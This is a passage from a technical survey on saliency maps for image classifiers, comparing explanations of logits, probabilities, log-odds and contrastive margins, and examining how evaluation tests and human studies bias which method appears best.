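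is the probability density of drawing image x together with class i, where Z is a constant that makes the total equal one. Bayes' rule then gives exactly the softmax formula for the probability of class i given the image. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of z_i shows which changes would make the image more typical of class i. In this reading, adding g changes how common the model takes an image to be, but not how it divides the image's probability among the classes.

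The logit z_a = log p_a + log Σ exp(z_k) is the sum of the class's log-probability and a term that all classes share. In the three-patch example, the hare's logit map is the sum of (0.117, 0.403, −0.190) from the log-probability and (1.383, 0.297, −0.010) from the shared term. The shared term accounts for about 92% of the body's score.

Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that logit maps look sensible when this implicit model resembles the real distribution of images. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with four versions of an 18-layer ResNet. The first had standard training. The second had an added penalty based on score matching, which pushes the implicit model towards the data. The third had a penalty with the opposite effect, and the fourth had a penalty on large gradients. To see whether the penalties worked, they changed random noise step by step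 to raise a class's logit, and checked how often a separate classifier recognised that class in the result.

| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |

They then took the pixels that each network's gradient map ranked lowest, replaced them with the image's average colour, and measured the network's accuracy. They chose accuracy because logit changes have the same shift problem as the maps. As the hypothesis predicts, networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty did best and the third network did worst.

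The two better networks might have scored well only because they tolerate missing pixels. In a second test, Srinivas and Fleuret used all four sets of maps to choose pixels for the standard network alone. The ranking was the same, and the maps from the two better networks beat the standard network's own maps. This controls for robustness but makes the test harder to interpret, because another network's gradients are a strange way to explain the standard network's decisions. The maps may score well because they mark the object, which all these networks had learned to recognise.

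Smoothness may matter more than density, since the gradient penalty produced the most recognisable images although it is not designed to model the data. The standard network assigned higher densities to noisy images than to real ones, so it is a poor model of images in at least one respect. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training would bring the implicit model close to the data. Still, they advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients, or to use them only on networks trained with one of the two helpful penalties.

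The logits of an ordinary classifier are not arbitrary, even though the softmax formula allows the same constant to be added to every logit without changing the probabilities. Training with plain gradient descent keeps the sum of the last layer's class weights near zero, so the logits average roughly zero on every image. Each logit is therefore already close to its difference from the average logit, which adding a constant cannot change. This is also why mean contrast barely changes a map. The logit map of such a network is thus a meaningful comparison of one class with the average class.

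This reasoning does not cover GPT-2, whose output layer shares its weights with its input embedding layer, or a network altered after training. But subtracting the average logit before computing the map would undo Lerma and Lucas's alteration with almost no extra computation. In the three-patch example, this gives (0.5, 0.567, −0.233) for the hare, whether or not the face adds 2 to every logit. Centring removes the arbitrary part of the logit, but it doesn't show what separates a hare from a rabbit, because with a thousand classes, most of those in the average are ones nobody would confuse with a hare.

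Gradients of probabilities can be unreliable too. Srinivas and Fleuret imagine adding a ripple to the training loss. A ripple with a height of 0.001 that oscillates 1,000 times faster than an ordinary sine wave changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 1. Two classifiers with nearly identical predictions can therefore have very different gradient maps. This weakness affects every method that relies on slopes, including those that use logits. A shift can also mislead methods that grey out whole patches and record a logit, because g may change a lot when a patch is greyed out.

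### Saturation: the size of a map and its pattern

The gradient of p_t equals the weighted contrast multiplied by p_t(1 − p_t), so it nearly vanishes when p_t is close to zero or one. If every logit in the three-patch example were 20 times as large, the hare, rabbit and fox logits would be 40, 30 and 0, and the hare probability would be about 0.99995. The factor p_t(1 − p_t) would fall from 0.245 to about 0.000045.

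The ears' gradient would then be 0.0009, compared with 0.231 in the original classifier, and the face's would be −0.00045. The body's would be practically zero, because the rabbit now has almost all the probability not assigned to the hare. These scores have the same proportions as the margin of hare over rabbit, (0, 1.0, −0.5). Saturation has therefore made the scores much smaller but their pattern more contrastive. Since programs usually rescale a map before displaying it, a user would see a clear contrast between the two animals.

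The gradient's small size for confident images matters when a program adds or compares maps from different images, because the confident ones then contribute almost nothing. It also matters when something else disturbs the gradient, such as training noise, which Srinivas and Fleuret note can easily dominate the tiny gradients of confident examples.

Rounding can destroy the pattern too. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds any probability above about 0.99999997 to exactly 1. A program that computes 1 − p_t from the rounded number gets zero, so the gradient of the class's own logit drops out and only the tiny terms for the rival classes remain. If the three-patch logits were 50 times as large, this would leave a faint, negative copy of the rabbit's map. The body should score about zero, but it would get the largest score in magnitude of the three patches, and that score would count against the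 hare.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows a case where saturation made Grad-CAM fail. A ResNet-18 gave the class "axolotl" a probability within 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, and Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when it started from the logit but not when it started from the probability. On a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, however, the probability map for the cat highlighted the cat, while the logit map highlighted the dog.

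When a class probability saturates, it does not always leave a useful contrast with one rival class, even with exact arithmetic. Eriksson and colleagues found that when the model classifies an image confidently, the remaining probability may be spread over many classes whose maps largely cancel out.

### Log-probabilities, log-odds and paths

The simplest remedy is to take the logarithm of the probability. The gradient of log p_t is (1 − p_t) times the weighted contrast. Removing the factor p_t helps when a class is very unlikely, but the remaining factor, 1 − p_t, still approaches zero when the classifier is confident in class t. In the enlarged three-patch example, the hare's log-probability gives almost the same tiny numbers as its probability.

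At any single image, the gradients of the probability and the log-probability have the same pattern. This explains a result that Lerma and Lucas reported without explanation. In preliminary tests, Grad-CAM produced barely distinguishable maps from probabilities and log-probabilities, while their own method, RSI Grad-CAM, produced visibly different maps in the example they show. RSI Grad-CAM combines gradients from a series of images between a starting image and the real one, and p_t differs from one image to the next.

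The log-odds of a class against all the others are a better remedy, because their gradient is the weighted contrast itself. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses them to trace a language model's answers to its training documents, and shows that their gradient with respect to the logits does not approach zero, however confident the model is. This gradient has an entry of 1 for the chosen class and negative entries that sum to −1 for the rest, so its length is between 1 and √2. In the enlarged example, the log-odds give (0, 20, −10). Calculating the log-odds from the logits, as z_t − log Σ exp(z_s) over the rivals, avoids the rounding problem.

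*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* proposes a different target, ReST, which adds the log-probability to the logit. ReST highlighted the right animal in both of the paper's examples, but it has two problems that the log-odds avoid. First, it keeps the logit's main weakness, which is that adding the same amount to every class's score changes the result. For the original three-patch classifier, ReST gives (1.617, 1.103, −0.390), and adding 2 to every class's score for the face changes the last number to 1.610. Second, when the classifier is confident, the log-probability's contribution vanishes and only the logit map remains.

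Saturation also affects methods that remove parts of the input. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a model with two redundant cues for the same answer. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. If removing the second cue lowered the log-odds by another 1.7, the probability would fall to 0.750. This drop would be about four times as large as the first, although both cues provide equal evidence.

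The paper therefore computes Shapley values from the log-odds. This requires no extra queries because each recorded probability can be converted to log-odds afterwards. However, an additive surrogate fitted poorly on both scales for a dataset of questions about pairs of sentences. It accounted for a median of 3% of the variation in the probabilities and 33% in the log-odds, though the paper cautions against comparing these figures directly because the targets differ.

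The right scale depends on the question. The probability, which hardly changes here, shows whether the model would still be confident without the first cue, while the log-odds show how much evidence the cue provides.

Integrated gradients work better under saturation because their scores sum to the change in the chosen output along the path, so they cannot all be zero if the output changes. In the enlarged three-patch example, the hare probability rises from one third for a grey image to 0.99995. Integrated gradients divide this rise into 0.162 for the body, 0.977 for the ears and −0.472 for the face. The body still gets a positive score because it helps rule out the fox early on the path.

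A vanishing gradient can be useful on such a path. After the class has become the top prediction, its logit may still fluctuate, and integrated gradients of the logit include those fluctuations. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) notes that the factor p(1 − p) can reduce their influence when the probability is near one, but not in general. The paper used logits because softmax can add its own saturation to the network's. Users of DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares a network's activity with its activity on a reference input, were also advised to use the scores before softmax.

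Some methods stop at the logit because softmax creates other problems for them. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) passes a language model's output back to its internal components. According to the paper, any error at the final softmax would spread through the whole network. The paper acknowledges that stopping at the logit misses components that suppress an answer, but suggests that one could include them without going through the softmax.

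### Temperature and calibration

Multiplying all the logits by 20 does not change the predicted class or move the decision boundary, but it does change the pattern of the probability map. Researchers usually describe this scaling with a temperature T, which divides every logit before softmax. The weight of rival s in the contrast is then exp(z_s/T) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all rivals. A low temperature concentrates the weight on the closest rival, and a high one spreads it more evenly.

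The table shows the weighted contrast for the hare at several temperatures. It leaves out the common factor 1/T, which only scales the whole map.

| Temperature | Hare probability | Rabbit's weight | Body | Ears | Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.99995 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | −0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.721 | 0.953 | 0.071 | 0.986 | −0.486 |
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.818 | 0.274 | 0.945 | −0.445 |
| 2 | 0.466 | 0.679 | 0.481 | 0.904 | −0.404 |
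| Very high | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.850 | −0.350 |

The first row is the max contrast and the last is the mean contrast, so the temperature determines where the weighted contrast lies between them. The logit map keeps the same pattern at every temperature. A probability map therefore doesn't depend on the arbitrary shift, but it does depend on the scale of the logits, which the predicted labels don't determine. Unlike a shift, a change of scale changes the probabilities, and we can use data to check whether the scale is appropriate.

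A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the predictions it makes with a probability of 0.7 are correct. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes temperature scaling as arguably the most common way to calibrate a network. This method sets the temperature T to the value that makes the probabilities best fit a separate set of labelled images. Deep networks are commonly overconfident, so T is usually above 1. Calibrating such a network and then explaining its probability moves the map towards the mean contrast, which gives less likely rivals more influence. Raising the temperature can also relieve saturation, but explaining the log-odds does this without changing the rivals' weights.

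*Calibrate to Interpret* (2022) reports that calibration made its best-performing method's maps smoother and improved their deletion scores on CIFAR-100. A deletion score measures how quickly a class's probability falls as a program removes the highest-ranked pixels. Temperature changes this probability directly, so a higher temperature can improve the score even if the map stays the same. A fair comparison would score the maps from before and after calibration at the same temperature.

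A network that is well calibrated on whole photographs may still be badly calibrated on images with large parts missing, which LIME and Shapley methods rely on. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) addresses this with ReCalX, which learns a separate temperature for each of ten levels of alteration. ReCalX keeps the predicted class on each altered image the same, but it can change the explanation, even one that uses margins. Suppose the network's margin of hare over rabbit is 0.5 whether or not the body is greyed out. If the full three-patch image has a temperature of 1 and the image without the body has a temperature of 2, the margin becomes 0.5 with the body and 0.25 without it, so the body now appears to favour the hare. This is reasonable as an explanation of the calibrated probabilities but misleading as an explanation of the network's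 own scores.

### Comparing the two in practice

Recent papers disagree about which score to explain, and some choose one without testing the other. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *GAUGE*, argue for logits. Their system classifies examples that combine different kinds of data, such as an image and a table of measurements, and fills in whatever is missing. It then estimates how much each piece of the input affects the predicted class, and gives less attention to pieces with little effect. They use the predicted class's logit for this estimate because the gradient of the log-probability becomes very small when the classifier is confident.

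This argument concerns the size of the scores, which hardly matters on four of the paper's six benchmarks. When an example has more than three pieces, as on those four, GAUGE subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation. This cancels any factor common to all the scores, unless the scores are so small that a built-in lower limit on the divisor takes effect. The paper compares its way of scoring pieces with four others but does not compare logits with probabilities.

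*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) uses the log-probability instead, to match the training theory it builds on. It studies how much a map changes when the image is slightly altered, and rescales every map to the same length, so the vanishing factor does not matter there either. In a piecewise linear network, the logit's gradient is constant within each linear region, but the log-probability's gradient can still change there because the probabilities of the rival classes change.

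The choice of score can have a large effect on the explanation. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranked the words in a prompt by their influence on a model's next word, and changed only the score it explained. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the logit's ranking scored 0.57 against the log-probability's and 0.62 against the probability's. The log-probability and probability rankings agreed least, at 0.47. This is surprising because the gradients of these two scores at a single input differ only by a positive factor, which cannot change a ranking. The disagreement presumably comes from combining several inputs or from numerical error.

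Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, compared explaining the logit with explaining the probability for image classifiers. Their version of integrated gradients follows a path that introduces the image's broad structure before its fine detail. They normally explain the probability, and switching to the logit made the results worse in all nine combinations of three datasets and three networks. The average score fell by 0.129, from about 0.40, but the ranking of the methods they compared stayed the same.

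Kim and colleagues used a score called DiffID, which measures how the network's confidence rises as a program inserts the highest-ranked pixels and falls as it deletes them. Like Wang and Wang's blurring experiment, it favours maps computed from probabilities. Logits may have done worse because they fluctuate late on the path. Kim and colleagues instead suggest that "saturated logits" have very small or unstable gradients, which is a less likely cause because the softmax, not the logit, makes gradients vanish near a probability of one. They also tested how well their method located objects, which would have been a useful second comparison, but they report only the DiffID result for logits.

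In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict a particular class whenever an image contained a special pattern, called a trigger, so they knew that a good map for that class should mark the trigger. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with those of the clean image and checked whether the network still predicted the trigger's class. They also measured how much of the trigger the highest-ranked pixels covered.

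Grad-CAM and a related method did better with probabilities, while integrated gradients and its relatives did better with logits. For methods based on the gradient at the image, logits located the trigger better, but neither score was consistently better at removing the trigger's effect. The results for Grad-CAM and integrated gradients are the reverse of what Lerma and Lucas advise. They generally prefer probabilities, partly because the training loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities, but they expect Grad-CAM to do better with logits because of vanishing gradients. They recommend probabilities for path methods such as integrated gradients, which are less affected by saturation.

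Yang and colleagues' result also conflicts with that of Kim and colleagues, and it is harder to attribute to the measure because the preferences stayed the same when they recorded changes in logits instead of probabilities. The gap between the two scores narrowed from CIFAR-10 to a set of traffic signs to ImageNet, which they attribute to the growing number of classes. But these datasets also differ in image size and content, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of classes.

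They also tried Wang and Wang's contrastive target, which did worse than the probability for Grad-CAM. If they used the weighted version, it should not have done worse, because the two targets give maps that differ only in scale. Rounding or a difference in the code could be responsible.

The trigger makes the right answer clear, but it also makes the task unlike most classification, because a trigger is evidence for only one class. A hare and a rabbit have similar bodies, so the same features can be evidence for both. A logit map's success on the trigger test therefore does not show that it would separate two similar animals.

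## Whether the tests can decide between the methods

In most experiments that compare these methods, researchers hide or change the regions that a map ranks highly and record how the classifier's output responds. They have to choose whether to record the logit of one class, its probability, a margin or the whole class-probability vector. The methods themselves differ in which of these outputs they explain, so this choice can determine in advance which method does better.

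### Winning by construction

Eriksson and colleagues object that Wang and Wang's experiments judge a map computed from a probability by its effect on that same probability. They call the results "very expected" and think the maps themselves may be the greatest contribution of Wang and Wang's paper.

The objection is close to a proof for the experiment that changes every pixel slightly. No pixel changes by more than 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one brightness level out of 256. If changes are small enough, changing each pixel in the direction given by the probability's gradient raises the probability as much as possible, so no other map can do better. The objection is weaker for the blurring experiment, which alters large parts of the picture. A gradient describes only small changes, so a map could show exactly how small changes to the photograph affect the probability and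 still fail to predict the effect of blurring out half the bird. Weighted contrast's success in the blurring experiment is some evidence that its pattern holds for larger changes too.

The three-patch classifier shows that the winner depends on the measure. The first three rows of the table give how much a score falls when one patch is grey. The last row gives the KL divergence from the full image's probabilities when only that patch is visible, so lower is better.

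| What the test records | Body | Ears | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the hare logit | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Fall in the hare probability | 0.122 | 0.232 | −0.102 |
| Fall in the margin of hare over rabbit | 0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Divergence with only this patch visible | 0.031 | 0.141 | 0.279 |

All twelve numbers describe the same classifier correctly, but the winning method depends on what the test records. The logit map ranks the body first, so it wins when the test records the hare logit. Weighted contrast ranks the ears first and wins when the test records the hare probability or the margin. SHAP-KL ranks the body first and wins on divergence, because the classifier can rule out the fox from the body but not from the ears alone.

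Zhou and Shah (2022) show in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that the problem is general. For any test of this kind, one can search directly for the explanation that gets the best score. For any explanation method, one can also invent a test on which it scores best, such as one that measures closeness to the method's own output. Occlusion scores each word of a text by how much the output changes when that word is removed. Zhou and Shah prove that it gets the best possible result on two published tests. One checks whether removing the top-scoring word changes the decision, and the other compares the ranking of words by score with their ranking by how much removing them changes the output.

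Zhou and Shah also searched for explanations that maximise a widely used combination of a deletion test and an insertion test. On a classifier of film reviews, these explanations scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME and 0.578 for SHAP. They also did well on average on other measures and were competitive on tests with a known answer, which suggests that they were not just exploiting quirks of the test. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who trusts a test should avoid optimising it. On this view, a map isn't flawed because it wins by construction, provided that the test measures something a user wants to know.

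### Which part of the output to record

Srinivas and Fleuret give a reason to reject one measure whichever map one prefers. If a researcher deletes pixels, turning image x into x′, the change in the logit has a simple meaning in their reading of the classifier as an implicit model of images:

z_i(x′) − z_i(x) = log( p(x′ | i) / p(x | i) )

Here p(x | i) is the model's density for image x within class i, so the test measures whether altering the image makes it more or less typical of the class, not whether the classifier can still tell that class from others. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording the change in probability or accuracy instead.

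Shift invariance leads to the same advice without the density model. If the face adds 2 more to every logit in the three-patch example, greying it out lowers the hare logit by 1.8 instead of raising it by 0.2. A map that ranks the face first then scores best on the logit test, although the classifier's probabilities are unchanged for every image.

This argument rules out the raw logit, but it gives no reason to prefer one of the probability, the accuracy and the margin over the others, because adding the same constant to every logit changes none of them. Each has its own bias. Accuracy changes only when the predicted label changes, and evidence shared between classes doesn't affect the margin. The probability mixes evidence for a class with evidence about its rivals, which defenders of single-class maps want to keep apart. They could record the logit minus the average logit instead.

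The measure that Jethani and colleagues use, iAUC, favours their side just as clearly. If the classifier's probabilities for the full image are accurate, a map's expected score for any given number of visible regions equals SHAP-KL's payoff, the negative KL divergence, plus an amount that is the same for every map. One map's expected score is therefore higher than another's only if its divergence is lower.

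Yet maps of the predicted class did better on average on the discharge summaries. The proof concerns the best possible map, and none of the three distribution-aware methods searches for that map directly. For example, iAUC averages over a growing set of top-ranked regions, whereas a Shapley value averages over all possible sets. A loss on a test that favours a method is therefore more informative than a win, because it shows that the method falls short of its aim.

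### Matching the test to the question

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that the user's question should determine the test. They classify questions by whether they contrast classes ("why husky and not shih-tzu?" rather than just "why husky?") and by whether they concern a single class or a group, such as all dogs. A map of fur texture may answer "why husky and not shih-tzu?" well but "why dog rather than cat?" badly.

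If someone wants to know why the classifier chose hare rather than rabbit, a test can fairly measure the margin between the two classes, even though contrastive maps will do well on it. The test can then show which contrastive method best explains the choice, and whether a map that works for tiny changes also works for large ones, but it cannot show that the user should have asked for a contrast. A logit map that scores badly was not designed to answer that question. The same applies to Williamson and colleagues' overlap test, which is a fair comparison between methods meant to separate classes.

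Xie and colleagues designed two measures for contrasts when they tested CWOX. Both start from a contrastive score for a class c and its rivals C′:

s(r) = P(c) · (1 − P(C′))

Here P(c) and P(C′) are the network's probabilities after the r − 1 highest-ranked pixels have gone. A good contrastive map should make the score fall quickly, because deleting evidence for a cello over a violin lowers the cello's probability and raises the violin's. Contrastive AUC (CAUC) adds up the score over the deletions and divides by the number of pixels in the image:

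CAUC = (1/n) Σ s(r)

The sum stops once every pixel with at least half the map's maximum value has been deleted, and a lower sum is better. If the maps being compared have different numbers of such pixels, Xie and colleagues use the smallest number for all of them.

The second measure, CDROP, deletes all of a map's own high-scoring pixels and takes the total fall in s. It divides this fall by a penalty that grows with the number of deleted pixels once they exceed 5% of the image. A higher CDROP is better.

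Xie and colleagues applied both measures to 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared CWOX against separate maps for each class and against two one-stage methods that contrast a class with all the other leading classes. One method subtracts the other classes' map from the class's own map, and the other multiplies the class's map by an inverted version of the other classes' map. They made the underlying maps with Grad-CAM or with RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records the class's probability. These are the results for a ResNet50.

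| Maps | CAUC, Grad-CAM | CAUC, RISE | CDROP, Grad-CAM | CDROP, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.00754 | 0.00518 | 0.0684 | 0.0819 |
| One stage, subtraction | 0.00719 | 0.00465 | 0.0701 | 0.0835 |
| One stage, multiplication | 0.00768 | 0.00496 | 0.0522 | 0.0701 |
| CWOX | 0.00578 | 0.00408 | 0.0821 | 0.0897 |

The order was the same on a second network, GoogleNet. Subtraction beat multiplication in every comparison in the paper's tables, although one sentence in the text states the opposite. With Grad-CAM, CWOX lowered CAUC by 23% compared with separate maps, while one-stage subtraction lowered it by 5%.

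The difference between CWOX and one-stage subtraction is partly circular. For each class, Xie and colleagues took C′ to be the other classes in its cluster, and CWOX's second stage subtracts the map for those same classes. The one-stage methods contrast the class with all the leading classes, including those that label a different object. The results show that CWOX achieves the contrast it aims for, but not that its clusters are the right sets of classes to contrast.

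The measures have technical problems too. A method's CAUC value depends on where the sum stops. The average for CWOX with Grad-CAM on the same network is 0.00578 in one comparison and 0.00311 in another, presumably because the second set of maps had fewer high-scoring pixels. CDROP depends heavily on its penalty. For the photograph with the cello, CWOX scored 0.505 and the separate map 0.309. If the image had the usual 224 by 224 pixels, removing the penalty would reverse the order, leaving falls of about 0.51 for CWOX and 0.79 for the separate map. The separate map lowered the score more, but it used 12,402 pixels, while CWOX used only 2,377. Xie and colleagues defend the penalty by arguing that too many highlighted pixels distract people.

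Elisha and colleagues object that both measures rely on an unstable threshold and multiply two probabilities. The multiplication does weaken the contrast. In the three-patch example, greying out the body lowers the score for hare against rabbit from 0.374 to 0.328, although the body does nothing to distinguish them. In a network with a thousand classes, blacking out the whole animal might bring both probabilities close to zero, and so bring the score close to zero too, which is the best possible value.

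Their alternative, the contrastive contrastivity score (CCS), subtracts one probability from the other. To compute it, they take a map of the evidence for class B over class A, black out between 10% and 90% of the pixels in steps, and average how far A's probability then exceeds B's. Blacking out everything no longer gives a perfect result. But CCS measures the gap rather than the change in the gap, so it also depends on how far apart the probabilities were before any pixels were blacked out.

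Iterated integrated attributions (IIA), which some of the same researchers had introduced earlier, did best on CCS and on three related measures for groups of classes. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it scored 25.1 on CCS, compared with 22.6 for Grad-CAM and 13.5 for integrated gradients. On CDROP, IIA came third. Elisha and colleagues count this against CDROP because IIA's maps look focused and contrastive. CDROP may well be flawed, but IIA's third place is evidence of this only if we already know that its maps are better.

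Their results also provide little evidence on whether to use a contrast at all, because they adapted the methods to the question behind each measure. For instance, they changed Grad-CAM to weighted contrast when the question was contrastive. The ranking by CCS is close to the one from an ordinary single-class deletion test. The only differences are that Grad-CAM swaps places with Score-CAM, and SHAP swaps places with integrated gradients.

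### Planting the evidence

All these tests damage the image, and a classifier may respond to the damage itself. Yang and colleagues point out that retraining the network on damaged images avoids this but changes the network being explained. Another approach is to build images for which the correct explanation is known.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generated 50 artificial bird species for *FunnyBirds*, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. A program can draw any bird without one of these parts. The training images include incomplete birds, with every species that fits the remaining parts counted as correct, so a missing beak is not unusual input for the network. They removed one part at a time, measured the effect on the network's output, and checked whether an explanation's scores for the parts agreed with the measured effects. Another test checked whether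 maps for different species highlighted the parts specific to each.

Even when an object can be removed cleanly, the test result still depends on how the effect is measured. Hesse and colleagues treat a background object as unimportant if removing it lowers the target logit by less than 5%. Adding the same amount to every class's logit could move an object across this limit without changing any prediction.

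*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses six kinds of shapes (filled and empty circles, squares and triangles) on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The networks reach about 99% accuracy even on test images with backgrounds they have not seen before, so the paper infers that they use the shapes and takes the shape's area as the correct map. This is reasonable for the question "where is the evidence for a filled circle?". But a filled circle differs from an empty one only in its interior, and from a filled square only in its outline. A contrastive map that correctly marked just the interior or just the outline would therefore lose points. The benchmark thus favours single-class maps, just as CAUC favours contrastive ones.

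Planting a feature does not guarantee that a network uses it either, since different networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that known answers from synthetic data are trustworthy only if the researcher also builds the model by hand. The three-patch classifier is built by hand, yet it still has two correct maps, one for the hare logit and one for the margin of hare over rabbit. Researchers can use known evidence to show that a map is wrong about the quantity it explains, but not to decide which quantity to explain. The backdoor-based benchmark avoids this ambiguity only because its trigger supports a single class.

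### Matching maps to labels

If the choice depends on what users want to know, one can test whether the maps help them. Xie and colleagues showed people a photograph, two labels that the network tends to confuse, and a map for each label, then asked them to match the maps to the labels and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The participants were 60 postgraduates on a machine-learning course and 60 first-year students with no experience of training deep networks. The researchers split each group at random into three subgroups and showed each subgroup maps from only one method.

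| Maps | Postgraduates: accuracy | Confidence | First-years: accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.45 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 1.4 |
| One stage, multiplication | 0.57 | 2.6 | 0.51 | 2.8 |
| CWOX | 0.83 | 3.6 | 0.75 | 3.4 |

With two maps and two labels, guessing should give about 0.5, so separate maps did not help and CWOX's maps helped a lot. The maps made by multiplication doubled the first-year students' confidence but left their accuracy at the level of guessing.

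The study compares CWOX with multiplication, the weaker of the two one-stage contrasts. Xie and colleagues chose multiplication because it came from earlier work and subtraction gives the same maps as CWOX when all the leading classes belong to one cluster. The results support contrasting the labels, but they don't show that two stages are better than one.

The task also favours maps that agree with what people already know about the objects, so it is unclear what a correct match shows. In one example, the labels are "ambulance" and "police van", and only one of CWOX's maps highlights a red cross. Anyone who knows what an ambulance looks like can match that map to its label without learning anything about the network. If the network had instead recognised ambulances by the road surface, a faithful map would have highlighted the road, and participants would probably have failed to match it.

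The participants who saw separate maps also had that knowledge, so it cannot explain the whole result. CWOX's maps must contain more information that distinguishes the labels, at least for the limited selection of images in the study. But a participant who matches the maps correctly may still be unable to predict how the network would classify another vehicle.

### Other studies with people

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) took more care to exclude prior knowledge. It tested Grad-CAM and three kinds of network designed to be interpretable, in studies with nearly 1,000 participants in total. In the main task, participants saw four possible predictions for an image, each with an explanation but no class name, and had to pick the correct one. In one version they were right only about 40% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. None of the four methods was contrastive, so the study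 does not show whether contrasts would have done better. The task also tests whether people can catch the network's errors, and even a perfectly faithful explanation may not reveal that a prediction is wrong.

A more direct test of understanding is to ask people what the model will do next. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) showed participants an ImageNet photograph, the YOLOv8 network's prediction and an explanation, then asked whether the network would label new images differently. Counterfactual explanations did better than importance scores for concepts by 6.8% in coverage and 14.2% in precision. In studies of this kind, coverage usually means how often participants feel able to answer, and precision how often their answers are right. The two kinds of explanation came from different methods, so the contrast that counterfactuals provide may not be the only reason they did better.

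*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) combined a human study with planted evidence. The researchers used a program that draws two kinds of animal made of blocks, which differ in leg position. They made colour a useful clue when the legs were ambiguous. They also correlated block shape with leg position, but it added no information. They then changed one attribute at a time to see what the trained network used. Changing the legs altered the prediction in 41.7% of cases, colour in 7.1%, block shape in 3.9% and background in 2.6%. The effect of the background had no consistent direction, so they counted it as irrelevant.

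In a study with 240 participants and a preregistered design and main analysis, people judged which of five attributes mattered to the network. One group saw counterfactuals, produced by moving an image's features at right angles to the decision boundary and turning the result back into a picture. A second group saw image regions for automatically discovered concepts. The third saw only a grid of 50 images sorted by the network's logit, with no explanation.

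| | All attributes | Legs | Colour | Background | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 90.3% |
| Sorted images | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% | 93.0% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and sorted images was not statistically significant (P = 0.441). Counterfactuals helped people find the legs and the colour but misled some of them about the background. Sixt and colleagues measured the generated pictures and found that the background changed slightly, by 0.045 compared with 0.662 for the legs. Twenty-one participants noticed this, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered. Counterfactuals can thus show several relevant attributes that occupy the same pixels, such as colour and shape, but users cannot easily tell how much each visible change contributed.

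*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) notes that only a few papers have tested counterfactual explanations of images on users. One of them, the bird-learning study by Goyal and colleagues, was too small to rule out a benefit.

Automatic measures are a doubtful substitute for such studies. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared people's ratings of counterfactual explanations on three datasets with standard measures of counterfactual quality. The correlations were generally weak and varied strongly between datasets. But ratings are also imperfect, because an explanation can be convincing without being informative. In the studies by Kim, Meister and colleagues, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.
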